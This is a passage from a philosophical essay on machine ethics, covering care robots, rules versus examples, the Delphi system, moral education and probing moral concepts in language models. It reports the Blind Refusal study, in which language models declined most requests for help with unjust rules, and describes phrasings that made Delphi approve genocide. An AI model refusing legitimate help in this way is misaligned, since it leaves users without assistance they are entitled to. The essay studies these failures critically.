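Developers can also avoid the problem by leaving the machine with few moral decisions. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, point out that people have always made dangerous technology safe by adding safety features or limiting where it could be used. Lawn mowers have guards, lift doors have sensors, and people keep chainsaws out of nurseries. Even an unpredictable system can be harmless if its possible actions are limited enough. The designers of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, could not predict its next move, but it could only make moves in Go.

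Van Wynsberghe and Robbins distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role in it. A therapy dog in a care home needs training to be safe with frail people, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system, checks the caller's speech and breathing during emergency calls for signs of a heart attack and passes the result to the operator, who decides what to do. A care robot could likewise help the woman off the kitchen floor, hand her the phone and let her choose whom to ring.

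Fixed rules are another possibility when a machine has to make a decision. Graff thinks they suit a domain if people can list nearly all the features that might matter and state without exceptions how each one matters. Graff suggests looking for decisions that a public body makes and where individual discretion would be inappropriate. Disaster triage is a plausible example, since most countries already use checklists or decision trees to decide which patients get scarce treatment first, partly so that the outcome doesn't depend on one nurse's intuitions.

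The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows what can happen when a domain only looks suitable for rules. Between 2004 and 2019, the tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay their benefits. Most had made innocent administrative mistakes. The causes were complex, but several politicians and journalists partly blamed the fact that officials relied on general checklists and algorithms and were not free to look at individual cases. Graff notes how hard it would be to write a rule that separates an honest mistake on a form from a malicious one.

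A machine with wider duties could refer difficult cases to people, but it would have to recognise which cases are difficult. Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, says that machines may be unable to do this too. A robot that missed the significance of the woman's plea would message her children without asking anyone. If it asked about every message instead, it would be of little use to its owners. The robot would also need to know whom to defer to, which is what the woman and her children disagree about.

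A machine sometimes has to act before it can consult a person. Sison and Redín report Formosa and Ryan's example of a self-driving car that has to brake in an emergency. Sison and Redín reply that nothing forces people to release such cars, and that the law could forbid systems that leave no room for a human decision. That is true, but avoiding moral judgement in this way would mean doing without the car.

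### Whether machines should have moral decisions at all

Some critics consider these limits the right policy rather than a second best. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reject each of the reasons that machine ethicists give for building machines that reason morally. They say that if the aim is to prevent harm, engineers should build safe machines and call them safe, because calling a robot "moral" encourages people to believe it cares about them. They propose a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

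Part of this dispute is over the definition of "artificial moral agent". In a joint reply, the machine ethicists Anderson, Neely and colleagues (2019) apply the term to a machine even if its designers have only built it to avoid unethical consequences. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reserve it for machines that reason about moral situations in ways that go beyond safety. Neither side objects to lift doors with sensors, though these might count as moral agents under the looser definition.

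Sparrow raises a deeper objection by comparing moral advice from an app with expert advice on practical matters. Adam's father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. With aggressive treatment he will probably live for another ten years with a reduced quality of life. Without it he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app that reproduces the advice of a panel of ethics experts extremely accurately, does what it suggests, and sleeps well. Brian uses an app to work out the interest on a mortgage, and Charles takes a trusted mechanic's advice about his engine. Sparrow thinks that Brian and Charles have behaved sensibly, but that Adam has hardly thought at all.

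Sparrow says the difference is that a moral dilemma belongs to a particular person. Anyone could do Brian's sum for him, but only Adam can make his own decision, and if he later regrets it he cannot pass the remorse on to the app. Sparrow adds that the force of moral advice depends partly on the life of the person who gives it. He concludes that engineers could at best build "a shallow simulacrum of ethics".

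Adam does seem shallow, but his mistake cannot be trusting an unreliable source, because the app in the story gives excellent advice. The example suggests that people should not hand over certain decisions, even if a machine can answer moral questions very well. Not every decision is a personal dilemma of this kind. When a care robot has to choose between ringing a nurse and ringing a daughter, no one has shirked a decision that was theirs to make, except perhaps whoever put the robot there. Sparrow's argument may even help with the kitchen case, because what to tell the children seems to be the woman's decision, and that is a reason for the robot not to make it for her.

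Lazar thinks the more cautious policies cannot last. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for people with some independence, already work across a huge variety of software and situations. Any set of instructions will therefore be incomplete and ambiguous, and somebody or something must interpret it. If people review every decision, they lose most of the benefit of having agents. Lazar concludes that some automated system must be able to recognise the relevant reasons.

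Lazar calls it a category mistake to think that security engineers could avoid the need for moral judgement by surrounding an unchanged agent with filters and monitors, because a monitor that blocks wrongful actions must itself distinguish them from rightful ones.

The argument applies to capable agents with wide duties. Lazar agrees that developers could avoid the need for interpretation by restricting what agents can do, but he thinks this would waste much of the agents' value and become harder as they improve. Someone who cares more about safety may accept these drawbacks. A system can recognise reasons more or less well, so the argument doesn't settle how much understanding an agent would need for a given job.

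### What blind rule-following costs

*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested whether language models distinguish rules that deserve compliance from rules that don't. In the control cases, a legitimate authority applied a just rule fairly. In the others, the authority had no standing to impose the rule, the rule was indefensible, somebody was applying it unfairly, or the user had a compelling reason for an exception. Examples include a journalist working under authoritarian censorship and an employee whose workplace had changed a rule retroactively.

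The team used a model to write 1,290 requests for help, involving 19 kinds of authority from national governments to landlords and families. Each user asked for help breaking the rule, not drafting a complaint. Automated checks rejected cases in which a reasonable person could defend the rule, or in which the method of evasion gave a separate reason to refuse. The team then sent the requests to 18 model configurations from seven families, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4. Another model, without being told which model wrote each reply, sorted the replies into those that helped, those that refused outright and those that deflected, for example by offering sympathy or suggesting legal channels. Two human reviewers agreed closely with its sorting.

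The models helped in 24.6% of 19,430 replies about defeated rules, meaning those that didn't deserve compliance, and in 4.2% of replies about just ones. They were somewhat sensitive to the difference, but still declined about three times in four when the rule was defeated. Some of the requests involved knowledge that could itself be dangerous, such as how to get round a security system. Excluding these, the models still declined 59.6% of the time.

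The GPT-5.4 models helped with between 7.7% and 10.8% of requests about defeated rules. Grok 4 helped with 58.0%, but also with 33.5% of requests to evade just rules. The gap between its two rates, 24.5 percentage points, is slightly wider than the average of about 20, but Pattison and colleagues call the model more permissive rather than more discriminating. Claude and Gemini did best overall, though no model combined a high rate of help against defeated rules with a low rate against just ones.

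The 75.4% figure for "refusals" needs careful reading because it includes deflections. Sending a tenant to a housing lawyer, instead of explaining how to get round the landlord, may be good advice. A model also cannot check whether the user's story is true. The cases were all fairly obvious injustices, so the results do not show how models treat rules that reasonable people disagree about.

More surprisingly, the models discussed whether the rule deserved compliance in 57.5% of the replies about defeated rules. More than half of the replies that declined to help did so too. Human reviewers thought the judging model counted these discussions too generously, so the true share is probably lower. Still, many of the models seem to have noticed what was wrong with the rule and declined anyway, which looks more like a failure to act on reasons than a failure to see them. Lazar blames post-training,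 and suspects that teaching models to obey the rules that apply to them also makes them enforce other people's rules on users. If so, the study measures what goes wrong when a model's conduct depends too little on the reasons, whether or not the model could have explained them.

### When a machine overrides people

A model that weighed the reasons for every rule could make the opposite mistake. It might decide that a good rule was unjust, or that a person's reasonable wish was bad for them, and act accordingly. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins raise this worry about robots meant to prevent people from misusing them. An elderly man asks his robot to fetch a fourth glass of wine. If the robot refuses, it may protect his health, but it also takes away a decision he is entitled to make in his own home.

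In their other example, a couple have been drinking, an argument turns violent, and the woman runs to her car, which has a breathalyser and won't start. This important case counts against fixed rules at least as much as against moral judgement. The breathalyser traps her because it responds only to alcohol. A system that could take account of her reason for driving might let the car start, but it might also let it start for a drunk driver who invented an emergency.

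Some enthusiasts think machines would be better than people at ethics and should therefore override them. The computer scientist James Gips, whom van Wynsberghe and Robbins quote, suggested in 1994 that a robot could live as a moral saint. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that people disagree about the standard for judging whether a machine is better at ethics. If a machine reached a conclusion that nearly everyone found wrong, people could not tell whether it had discovered a moral truth or made a mistake, so they would have to take its superiority on faith. A robot's errors could also spread further than one nurse's, since the same software might make the same decision in thousands of homes.

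These dangers come mostly from giving a machine the authority to act on its judgement, and developers can limit that authority without making the judgement worse. A robot in the kitchen might work out that the woman's wrist needs attention, that her children are worried about her, and that she has good reasons for not wanting them to know. It could tell her all this and offer to ring the nurse. If she refused that as well, it would have to decide whether her injury was serious enough to overrule her, or follow a rule somebody else had written for such cases.

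## Whether rules or examples can teach right conduct by themselves

A developer can prepare a robot for difficult cases by writing rules for it or by training it on examples of good decisions. The main argument for the reliability claim is that neither will be enough unless the robot also grasps why those decisions are good:

1. A reliable robot must get new cases right.
2. No finite set of rules or examples settles what is right in new cases.
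3. Only a grasp of the grounds settles it.
4. So a reliable robot must grasp the grounds.

The same reasoning supports the teachability claim, because a learner who cannot grasp the grounds has only the rules and examples. Few people would deny that a robot with wide duties must cope with new cases, though a machine with one narrow job may hardly meet any. There are good arguments that rules and examples do not cover every case, but it is much harder to show that handling the remaining cases requires a grasp of the grounds.

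### Why rules run out

In *Virtue and Reason*, the philosopher McDowell (1979) describes a kind person as someone who can reliably tell when a situation calls for kindness. This takes more than being gentle with people's feelings. A teacher who can't bear to disappoint one pupil might raise his mark and so cost another pupil a prize she had earned. A kind teacher would see that the second pupil's claim to the prize matters more here than the first pupil's disappointment. McDowell concludes that kindness and fairness belong to a single ability to see what a situation requires.

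McDowell thinks nobody could write this ability down as a set of rules. However subtle the rules were, a case would eventually turn up in which following them mechanically seemed wrong even to their author. This could happen without her changing her mind, because no general formula could have captured her view. Graff calls this the uncodifiability thesis. The rules leave out moral sensitivity, the skill of noticing which features of a situation matter morally, and how.

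The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, whom Graff quotes, supports the thesis by arguing that a rule can only mention features that might recur. Some of what matters between two friends is their shared history, which cannot recur. Nussbaum compares moral skill to playing jazz. She allows rules a limited role, but thinks people need moral sensitivity to know when and how to apply them.

Graff applies this to machines. A programmed rule has the form *F*₁, …, *F*ₙ → *A*, meaning that the machine does *A* whenever a situation has features *F*₁ to *F*ₙ. Under one such rule, a care robot might alert the family whenever a patient refuses a medicine and going without it raises the risk of a fatal disease. Whether it should do so depends on how clearly the patient is thinking and how overbearing the family is. The programmer could add the condition that the family is "appropriately concerned", but would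 then need rules for recognising appropriate concern, which people show in countless ways, such as their tone of voice and how often they visit.

People also miss morally important features, so Graff considers whether rule-following machines are any worse. Graff answers that a person who accepts a correction may become more perceptive in general, while a programmer who adds a rule fixes only one kind of mistake.

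The uniqueness of human relationships is weaker evidence for the thesis than Nussbaum's example suggests. Every fall is unique too, but a good rule can ignore differences that don't matter, such as the colour of the kitchen tiles. The thesis requires that situations keep presenting features that matter but aren't on the rule's list. This is plausible for family quarrels but much less so for lift doors. *Virtues and rules* describes attacks on "algorithmic" or "mechanical" ethics as one of the best-known rhetorical tropes in contemporary philosophy. Someone can believe in moral rules without thinking that people should apply them mechanically.

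McDowell's thesis is also about rules that people can state. A trained neural network computes its answers from a finite set of numbers, but people usually can't restate those numbers as a list of principles. Graff notes that the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, who doubts that morality depends on principles, suggested neural networks for this reason. In 2006, Guarini trained one on 60 college students' intuitions about moral cases, and it extended them to new cases with some accuracy. Developers of language models can even use vague rules, such as "tell the family if they would handle it well". The model has to interpret such a rule to apply it, so its behaviour depends greatly on what it has learned from examples.

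### How many rules fit the examples

Suppose the care robot's decision whether to message the family after a fall depends on five yes-or-no questions. Is the injury minor? Is the patient lucid? Has the patient asked for silence? Can a nurse come? Does the family share the care? The answers give 2⁵ = 32 possible situations. A complete verdict rule assigns "message" or "keep quiet" to each of them, so there are 2³² possible rules, or about 4.3 billion.

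Now suppose the developers label 20 of the 32 situations with the right verdict. A rule that fits these labels can yield either verdict in each of the other 12 situations, so 2¹² = 4,096 rules fit. For any one of the 12, half of these rules yield "message" and half yield "keep quiet", so the labels alone give the robot no reason to prefer either answer. The developers could label all 32 situations, but with 30 questions instead of five there would be more than a billion situations to label.

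McDowell takes a similar example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil learns to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 and does so correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004 and 1,008. Everything he wrote before 1,004 fitted the rule "add 2", and he may even have said that he was adding 2 each time. Stating the rule doesn't rule out this mistake, because he can misinterpret the rule as well as the examples. He could also misinterpret a second rule explaining how to interpret the first.

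A learner, human or machine, can generalise from a finite set of examples to new cases only if it tends to prefer some rules over others. Suppose the robot can learn only rules that depend on just one of the five questions, together with "always message" and "never message". That leaves 12 possible rules, and any two of them differ on at least 16 of the 32 situations. The 20 labelled situations must include at least four of those differences, so at most one rule can fit all 20 labels. If the right rule is among the 12, the robot will find it and get every new situation right.

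The same tendency can mislead the robot. Suppose it should keep quiet only when the patient is lucid *and* has asked for silence. If none of the 20 examples involves a confused patient asking for silence, the simpler rule "keep quiet when asked" fits them all. But that rule is wrong in eight of the 12 remaining situations.

### When a proxy stops working

A learner may also go by something that usually accompanies the reason an act is right or wrong, instead of the reason itself. Suppose a robot is allowed to discuss a patient's health with a visitor only if the patient has agreed. The developers train it in private houses, where the people patients trust nearly always have a front-door key and other visitors hardly ever do. A robot that goes by the key will make about 20 mistakes in 1,000 visits.

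The company then sells the robot to a block of sheltered flats, where the cleaners have keys and the grandchildren ring the bell. Here, having a key matches the patient's agreement in only 60% of visits, so the robot's error rate rises from 2% to about 40%, although nothing inside it has changed. A robot that relied on the patient's agreement would do as well in the flats as in the houses, provided it could still find out whether the patient had agreed.

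Good results in the houses would not reveal the problem, because the flats have a different mix of visitors. More training data could help, since 10,000 visits would include about 200 in which judging the visitor by the key led to the wrong decision. But the robot might learn these as 200 separate exceptions and keep judging everyone else by whether they had a key. The developers could deliberately add visits by trusted people without keys and strangers with keys, but they would first have to suspect that keys were the problem.

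Graff gives a similar example. A forgetful patient must avoid gluten, and his robot learns from examples to step in when he tries to buy bread. If it has learned to react to anything shaped like bread, it will also stop him from buying a gluten-free loaf. People would see that the point was to protect him from gluten.

### Sharing a form of life

People seem to learn the intended lesson from far fewer examples than the arithmetic would require. Graff explains this with Wittgenstein's idea of a form of life, people's shared background of practical understanding and experience. Graff quotes the philosopher Stanley Cavell, who points out that a child can learn from adults because she already looks where they point, laughs at what they laugh at and comforts what they comfort. Some of these responses come from human biology and others from upbringing.

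Suppose a father tells his daughter that she shouldn't have hidden her brother's bear, and asks how she would feel if someone hid hers. His question and tone of voice show her what kind of wrong she has done, so she is unlikely to conclude that the rule is only about bears. A machine trained only on labels gets the verdict "wrong", or perhaps a number for how wrong the act was. In Graff's view, it lacks the empathetic understanding that would help it see the point of the example.

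Graff thinks people also rely on a shared form of life to check whether someone has learned. They listen to the reasons a person gives and how she gives them, since an excuse for a broken promise can sound regretful or indifferent. Without such signs, developers have only statistics, which can mislead. For example, a network that correctly labels a picture of a panda may label it a gibbon after a change to the picture too small for people to notice.

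Enough training examples have largely solved image recognition and text writing, but Graff doubts that they would do the same for morality. A photograph contains everything an image classifier needs, but a moral decision may depend on several senses and on years of shared memories, which are hard to put into a training example. Society also changes in ways that past examples don't cover, as when recreational drones appeared in public places.

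These arguments support a more cautious conclusion than the four-step argument does. Graff accepts that a machine trained on examples could in principle behave as well as a good person, or better, but thinks nobody could reliably predict that it would. This problem of assurance could arise even if the machine had everything it needed to behave well.

A shared form of life also better explains why people generalise in the same way than why they generalise rightly. Neighbours who shared a form of life once defended slavery together. A reassuring tone of voice is not always good evidence of moral competence either, since skilled confidence tricksters can sound reassuring.

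### Delphi

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI put a system called Delphi online and invited the public to ask it moral questions. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations, as they describe in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). For example, "helping a friend" was judged good and "helping a friend spread fake news" was judged bad. Many of the situations came from Reddit, and paid online workers supplied the judgements, which were short verdicts such as "it's rude", with no explanation. The team started from a language model already trained on a large body of text and then on common-sense questions.

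Delphi's verdicts on new examples from the same collection matched the workers' in 92.8% of cases, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) later reported 79.5% for GPT-4. These percentages measure agreement with workers who were mostly educated white Americans. GPT-4 had no special training in predicting their verdicts, so its lower score may not mean that its moral judgement was worse.

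Delphi scored 86.9% after training on only 0.1% of the examples, fewer than 2,000 judgements. Those few labels could not by themselves have determined the verdicts on the rest of the collection. The model's earlier training on text must have given it a strong tendency to generalise as the workers did.

Variety also helped more than quantity. Training on a mixture of bare actions, such as "speaking", and actions in context, such as "speaking loudly in a library", produced 89.7% accuracy, compared with 87.1% from training on seven times as many examples of bare actions alone.

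The team also wrote 259 new situations by adding details to simple ones. Delphi rated killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. When an added detail changed people's verdicts, Delphi's always moved in the same direction, but by the same amount in only 74.5% of cases.

The public soon found wordings that Delphi handled less well. The Verge's *The AI oracle of Delphi uses the problems of Reddit* (2021) reported that Delphi rated "drunk driving" as wrong but "having a few beers while driving because it hurts no-one" as acceptable. It approved almost anything, including genocide, when users added "if it makes everyone happy". It labelled making pancakes "without apologizing" as rude, and rated having an abortion as okay but "aborting a baby" as murder. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* found that Delphi rated spending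 $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children as okay but spending $15 billion as wasteful.

Many of these errors resemble the front-door key example. In ordinary writing, people who mention that an act makes everyone happy are usually describing something harmless, so the phrase is a fair guide to the verdict. It stops being one when someone uses it to describe genocide.

However, some changes of wording should change the answer. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people to make statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them, but only 0.2% when the team changed "have" to "should have". A statement without "should" can describe the world as it is, and in many places poor people do not enjoy all their rights.

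The institute soon changed the website's wording from Delphi "says" to Delphi "speculates", as The New York Times' *Can a machine learn morality?* (2021) reported, and warned people not to use its answers as advice. Jiang and colleagues later tried two repairs. They retrained Delphi on corrected answers to about 78,000 questions from the public, which cut the share of rights it rejected from 1.3% to 0.7%. They also combined Delphi's verdicts with ten general moral rules, such as "do not kill", and used a program to look for the most consistent overall judgement. This raised accuracy by 3.7% on difficult questions, such as those about genocide for the greater good, but lowered it by 2.0% on ordinary ones. Because a rule against killing includes a ground, the hybrid was a small test of adding grounds to examples, and it helped most where the examples had been misleading.

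Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that better accuracy would not have solved the project's problems. A model trained on examples can be trusted on new cases only if the examples represent them, and they see no way to determine what a representative sample of moral situations would be. If they are right, the 92.8% figure is weak evidence of how Delphi would do outside its own collection. They add that a short phrase leaves out who is acting and in what circumstances. People can also choose differently when they read about a dilemma than when they face it in virtual reality.

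They also object to treating the average opinion as the right one, because moral questions have no answer that somebody can check by measurement. A crowd's average guess at the weight of an ox can come very close to the truth because the ox has a true weight that somebody can check. In parts of Europe most people hold prejudices against Roma, and a model trained on their judgements could learn those prejudices. *Do androids dream of being good people?* similarly criticises the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected the public's views on how self-driving cars should behave in accidents.

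Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi describes people's judgements without endorsing them. Talat and colleagues reply that telling someone "it's wrong" is already a moral prescription. Their objection to averaging judgements is a strong one against copying the majority, but a developer could choose better judges and still teach by example. The objection is stronger against a system that can only copy verdicts, because such a system cannot use the reasons for one verdict to criticise another. Reformers used reasons in this way when they argued that whatever made it wrong to enslave one person made it wrong to enslave anyone.

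Later researchers have tried to find out what such systems learn. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) gave Delphi adapted versions of standard ethics questionnaires to see which moral principles it had learned without anyone stating them. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned to classify moral content generalise poorly. It also proposes a way to measure how much a model's success on an unseen case depends on that case's similarity to its training examples.

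### Whether only a grasp of the grounds will do

The robot that could learn only 12 simple rules is a counterexample to the claim that only a grasp of the grounds settles new cases. If the right rule is one of the 12, the robot gets every new situation right without grasping anything, because its built-in tendency to generalise happens to suit the task. McDowell considers the "courage" of a lioness defending her cubs a blind instinct, but such an instinct might work perfectly well against an animal she has never met.

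A defender of the argument can reply that simple tendencies work only in simple surroundings. To be reliable in every home, a robot would have to handle visitors with and without keys, and patients who say "please" and those who don't. It would have to base its decisions on the relevant grounds rather than on proxies for them, as moral competence requires.

That seems correct, but the defender must still say what "grasp" means. If depending on the grounds in this way counts as grasping them, the argument succeeds, but its conclusion is modest because it doesn't require the robot to explain itself, hold moral beliefs or care about anyone. If grasping the grounds requires more than this, a robot could apparently be reliable without grasping them.

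The example of Wittgenstein's pupil is meant to show that rules and examples do not settle new cases, but understanding the grounds does not seem to settle them either. Someone who knows that lying is wrong because it deceives people still has to decide whether a surprise party or a bluff at poker is the same sort of deception. Samir saw every reason for and against warning his friend but could not tell which were stronger. People who know the grounds still rely on some further tendency to apply and weigh them well.

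Teaching the grounds may still be the most practical way to make a robot reliable. A developer who removes proxies one at a time will never finish, but a robot that has learned to ask whether the patient agreed can move from houses to flats without learning about keys. This is a good reason to teach the grounds, though it doesn't prove that a robot must grasp them to be reliable.

Graff's claim that machines don't share the human form of life also looks weaker for language models than for networks trained only on labels. Cavell's list of what people share includes a sense of what is outrageous, what is similar to what else, and what counts as a rebuke or as forgiveness. People have written extensively about all of these, and pretraining on that writing could give a model many of the same tendencies, as Delphi's quick learning suggests. Developers can also explain a mistake to a language model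 in words, or ask it to consider the other person's point of view, which Graff thought impossible with a neural network.

*Meaning Is Use*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that a model which uses words correctly understands them. It draws on Wittgenstein's view that understanding a word means knowing how to use it in activities such as ordering, joking and questioning. The post admits that Wittgenstein would have disagreed, because he thought language inseparable from human life. *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding* likewise asks whether a word's numerical relationships to other words are the same kind of context as the frame of meaning in which people use it.

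A model's reliability depends more on whether what it has learned from text carries over to new cases than on whether it shares a human form of life. The model seems most likely to fail where people respond to things they seldom write down, such as a patient's slight pause before she says she is fine.

In *Triangles, Justice, and AI*, Asghari and Bialy tested how well seven language models could apply what they had learned to an unfamiliar case. They invented a society of sentient geometric shapes and asked the models to apply to it the rival theories of justice developed by the philosophers John Rawls and Robert Nozick. One model showed a sophisticated understanding of the theories, while others gave confused or generic answers. All seven had presumably learned from plenty of human writing about justice, so such writing can help a model handle an unfamiliar case well but does not guarantee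 that it will.

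## Whether understanding must come before teaching or can result from it

The teachability claim makes moral understanding a precondition of learning right conduct, but "precondition" can mean several things. It may mean something the learner must already have, as a student must already speak French to follow a literature course in French. It may mean a capacity to acquire understanding, as a baby can learn French but a cat cannot. Or it may mean a result the teaching must produce before it is complete, as a teacher who has promised a student fluency has not finished until the student is fluent.

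There are three corresponding requirements for teaching a care robot to keep confidences:

- *Prior understanding.* The robot must already grasp why breaking a confidence is wrong before anyone can teach it to keep one.
- *Capacity.* The robot need not grasp this yet, but it must be able to come to grasp it.
- *Completion.* Teaching can begin with a robot that understands nothing, but nobody has finished teaching it until it understands.

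### If understanding has to come first

Requiring prior understanding leads to a puzzle:

1. A teacher can teach morality only to someone who already understands it.
2. Nobody understands morality until a teacher has taught them.
3. So nobody could ever begin to understand it.

Many people do understand morality, at least in part, so one of the premises must be false.

Plato's *Meno* contains an early version of this puzzle. It opens with Meno asking whether virtue comes from teaching, practice or nature. Later he asks Socrates how anyone can look for a thing without knowing what it is, or recognise it after coming across it. Socrates restates this as a dilemma. People have no need to look for what they already know, and they cannot look for what they don't know, because they don't know what to look for. A learner seems to face the same problem, since a robot with no idea why confidences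 matter seems unable to tell a good explanation of why they do from a bad one.

Socrates answers that the soul learned everything before birth and that what people call learning is recollection. To demonstrate, he asks an enslaved boy with no training in geometry to find a square with twice the area of one whose sides are two feet long. The boy first doubles the sides to four feet, which gives 16 square feet instead of eight, then tries three feet and gets nine. Socrates then uses questions to lead him to the square built on the diagonal of the original, which has an area of eight square feet.

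The boy could not have followed the questions unless he could already count squares and see that 16 is too many, even if the questions give the answer away, as readers have long complained. He understood enough to recognise the next step but not enough to take it alone. The dilemma leaves out this possibility because it is framed as if understanding were all or nothing. Boyd's example of Sarah, who applied what she knew about hitting her sister to hitting her brother, fits this pattern.

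This still doesn't explain where the child's first piece of understanding came from. Someone who insists that understanding must come before teaching can reject the second premise and say that the first piece came from nature or experience, not from a teacher. Plato's theory of recollection is one version of this reply. Anyone who gives it can keep the requirement, but must accept that people can come to understand morality without being taught.

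### From habit to reason

R. S. Peters, a British philosopher of education, raised a related problem about upbringing in *Reason and Habit* (1974). Small children cannot weigh reasons, so parents begin by training them in good habits. But the parents hope to raise an adult who acts for reasons and can criticise those habits. Peters asked how a child who starts with habits ever reaches understanding, or gets into "the palace of Reason through the courtyard of Habit and Tradition". Meno's doubt concerned an earlier step, whether someone without understanding could start learning.

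Philosophers call this the paradox of moral education, but Harðarson (2021) points out in *The Paradox of Moral Education and Locke's Second Perfection* that it isn't a logical contradiction. Children do grow up to think for themselves, and the puzzle is to explain how.

Vigani argues in *Habituation into Virtue and the Alleged Paradox of Moral Education* that the puzzle depends on a caricature of habit as mindless conditioning. Aristotle says that people need teachers to acquire good habits, but if habituation were mindless, they would only need someone to enforce the rules. Aristotle also thinks that people keep forming habits into adulthood, so habituation must happen alongside teaching by argument. Vigani's main example is saying "please" and "thank you". Even this seemingly mechanical habit requires a child to notice when somebody has done something for her.

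Harðarson finds a more detailed answer in the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke. Locke describes a drunkard who sees his health and money disappearing but still goes to the tavern, because knowing what is good for him does not make him uneasy enough to stay away. People can avoid this by not acting on a desire until they have examined it, and Locke thought they needed training in childhood to do so. On this view, some habits, above all the habit of stopping to think, make reasoning possible.

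Locke relied mainly on children's love of praise and fear of disgrace to instill such habits, and thought parents could later graft real moral principles onto these feelings. Harðarson accepts that some people who care about their reputation never get beyond conforming to norms they have not thought about. A model trained on a grader's approval may similarly never get beyond conformity.

### What Aristotle's beginner already has

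*Aristotle on learning to be good* (Burnyeat, 1980) reconstructs from Aristotle's ethics the best-known account of how habit can lead to understanding. Aristotle distinguishes "the that" from "the because". Someone with "the that" knows or believes that certain acts are just or noble, and someone with "the because" also understands why. In the terms used here, these are roughly moral knowledge and moral understanding. Aristotle thought that students needed only "the that" to begin studying ethics, and that his lectures could then help them towards "the because".

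Suppose a father tells his daughter that it is just to share her things. At first she takes his word for it. He then gets her to share in many situations, with friends and with children she doesn't much like, until she enjoys sharing because it is fair. According to Burnyeat, she has now learned for herself, and not merely heard, that sharing is just. She has also picked up a general attitude that no list of rules would capture. But she doesn't yet understand why sharing is just. When she does, she will also correct some of her earlier beliefs about which acts are just.

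Aristotle faced a version of Meno's puzzle. He says that people become just by doing just acts, but it may seem that only a just person can do them. He replies that someone can write a grammatical sentence by luck, or with help, before mastering grammar. The beginner's acts resemble a just person's, but Burnyeat explains that practice aims to produce a person who knows what she is doing, chooses such acts for their own sake, and has a settled character. *The Learner's Motivation and the Structure of Habituation in Aristotle* argues that beginners don't need virtuous motives either, because doing virtuous acts can reveal something to them and change what they want.

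What a learner must already have depends on the stage of learning. Students at Aristotle's lectures had to know which acts were just and take pleasure in the right things, because he thought habits must prepare a learner's soul, the way ground must be prepared before seed will grow. A toddler needs only a guide and the ability to feel pleasure and pain, which her parents can gradually attach to the right things. To benefit from argument, she may also need a sense of shame, which Vigani says children have by about the age of three.

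The learner must also be willing to listen. Aristotle quotes the poet Hesiod, who ranks the man who knows things for himself above the man who takes good advice, and says that a man who does neither is useless. Burnyeat thinks Aristotle meant this seriously. The man who takes advice can go on to learn "the because", the reasons why the advice is right, so he must be capable of understanding but need not understand yet.

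This account explains how a child comes to love just acts better than it explains how she comes to understand why they are just. Harðarson cites the philosopher Kristján Kristjánsson, who says that moral educators since Aristotle have added little on this point. The account also depends on the parents being right. Aristotle defended slavery, and a boy whose father taught him that owning people was noble might learn to enjoy owning them.

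### Giving children reasons

Parents sometimes explain why an act is wrong as they correct it. When a boy pushes another child over, his mother can threaten to take away his toys, or she can point out that the push made the other child cry. Psychologists call the second approach induction. Unlike the threat, which he can escape by not getting caught, it gives him a reason not to push that still applies when his mother is out of the room.

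In *From Discipline to Internalization*, Hoffman (2000) argues that children's guilt and concern for others originate in discipline encounters, especially those in which the child has harmed someone. In a discipline encounter, a parent tries to change a child's behaviour against the child's will. In Hoffman's 1963 study of preschoolers, parents needed two or three attempts on average, though one encounter took 17, and the children complied in over 80% of encounters. Hoffman treats compliance as secondary to the moral question of whether a child wants to avoid doing harm even when nobody is watching, or at least feels guilty after doing harm and tries to make up for it.

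Parents may have only a modest influence on how kind and helpful their children are. Van der Storm, van Lissa and colleagues, in *Maternal and Paternal Parenting and Child Prosocial Behavior*, combined 29 studies and found small associations between parenting and this behaviour, 0.10 for fathers and 0.12 for mothers, which account for only about 1% of the differences between children. These averages cover parenting in general, so they don't show whether giving reasons works better than punishment. Children's behaviour could also affect how parents treat them, since a considerate child is easier to reason with.

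Giving reasons also draws on things the child already has. When a mother tells her toddler "she's crying because you pushed her", the toddler must already know what crying is and that pushing can cause it, and probably has to mind that the other child is upset. The toddler doesn't need to know why hurting people is wrong, which is what the mother is trying to teach.

### What pretraining supplies

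Developers train a language model's conduct only after pretraining has exposed it to an enormous number of stories, quarrels and arguments about right and wrong. Lazar thinks models clearly pick up some deep moral understanding from learning to predict this text. He finds it puzzling that they learn good moral reasoning from text that also contains so much bad reasoning, and asks whether later training partly draws out knowledge the model already has. If it does, Plato's theory that learning is recollecting what one already knows describes language models better than it describes people.

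Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for moral concepts inside 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Seven were base models, which had only been pretrained, and the other seven were versions of the same models trained further to follow instructions. Any moral concepts found in the base models must come from pretraining.

The team used moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern they collected about 200 one-sentence scenarios, such as a man sniggering at a cancer patient's bald head. They also collected a similar number about behaviour that was merely unconventional.

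As a model reads a scenario, each layer, or stage of its processing, produces a list of thousands of numbers, *h*. To find a direction for care, the team took averages of these lists and subtracted one from the other:

*v* = (average *h* for care scenarios) − (average *h* for comparison scenarios)

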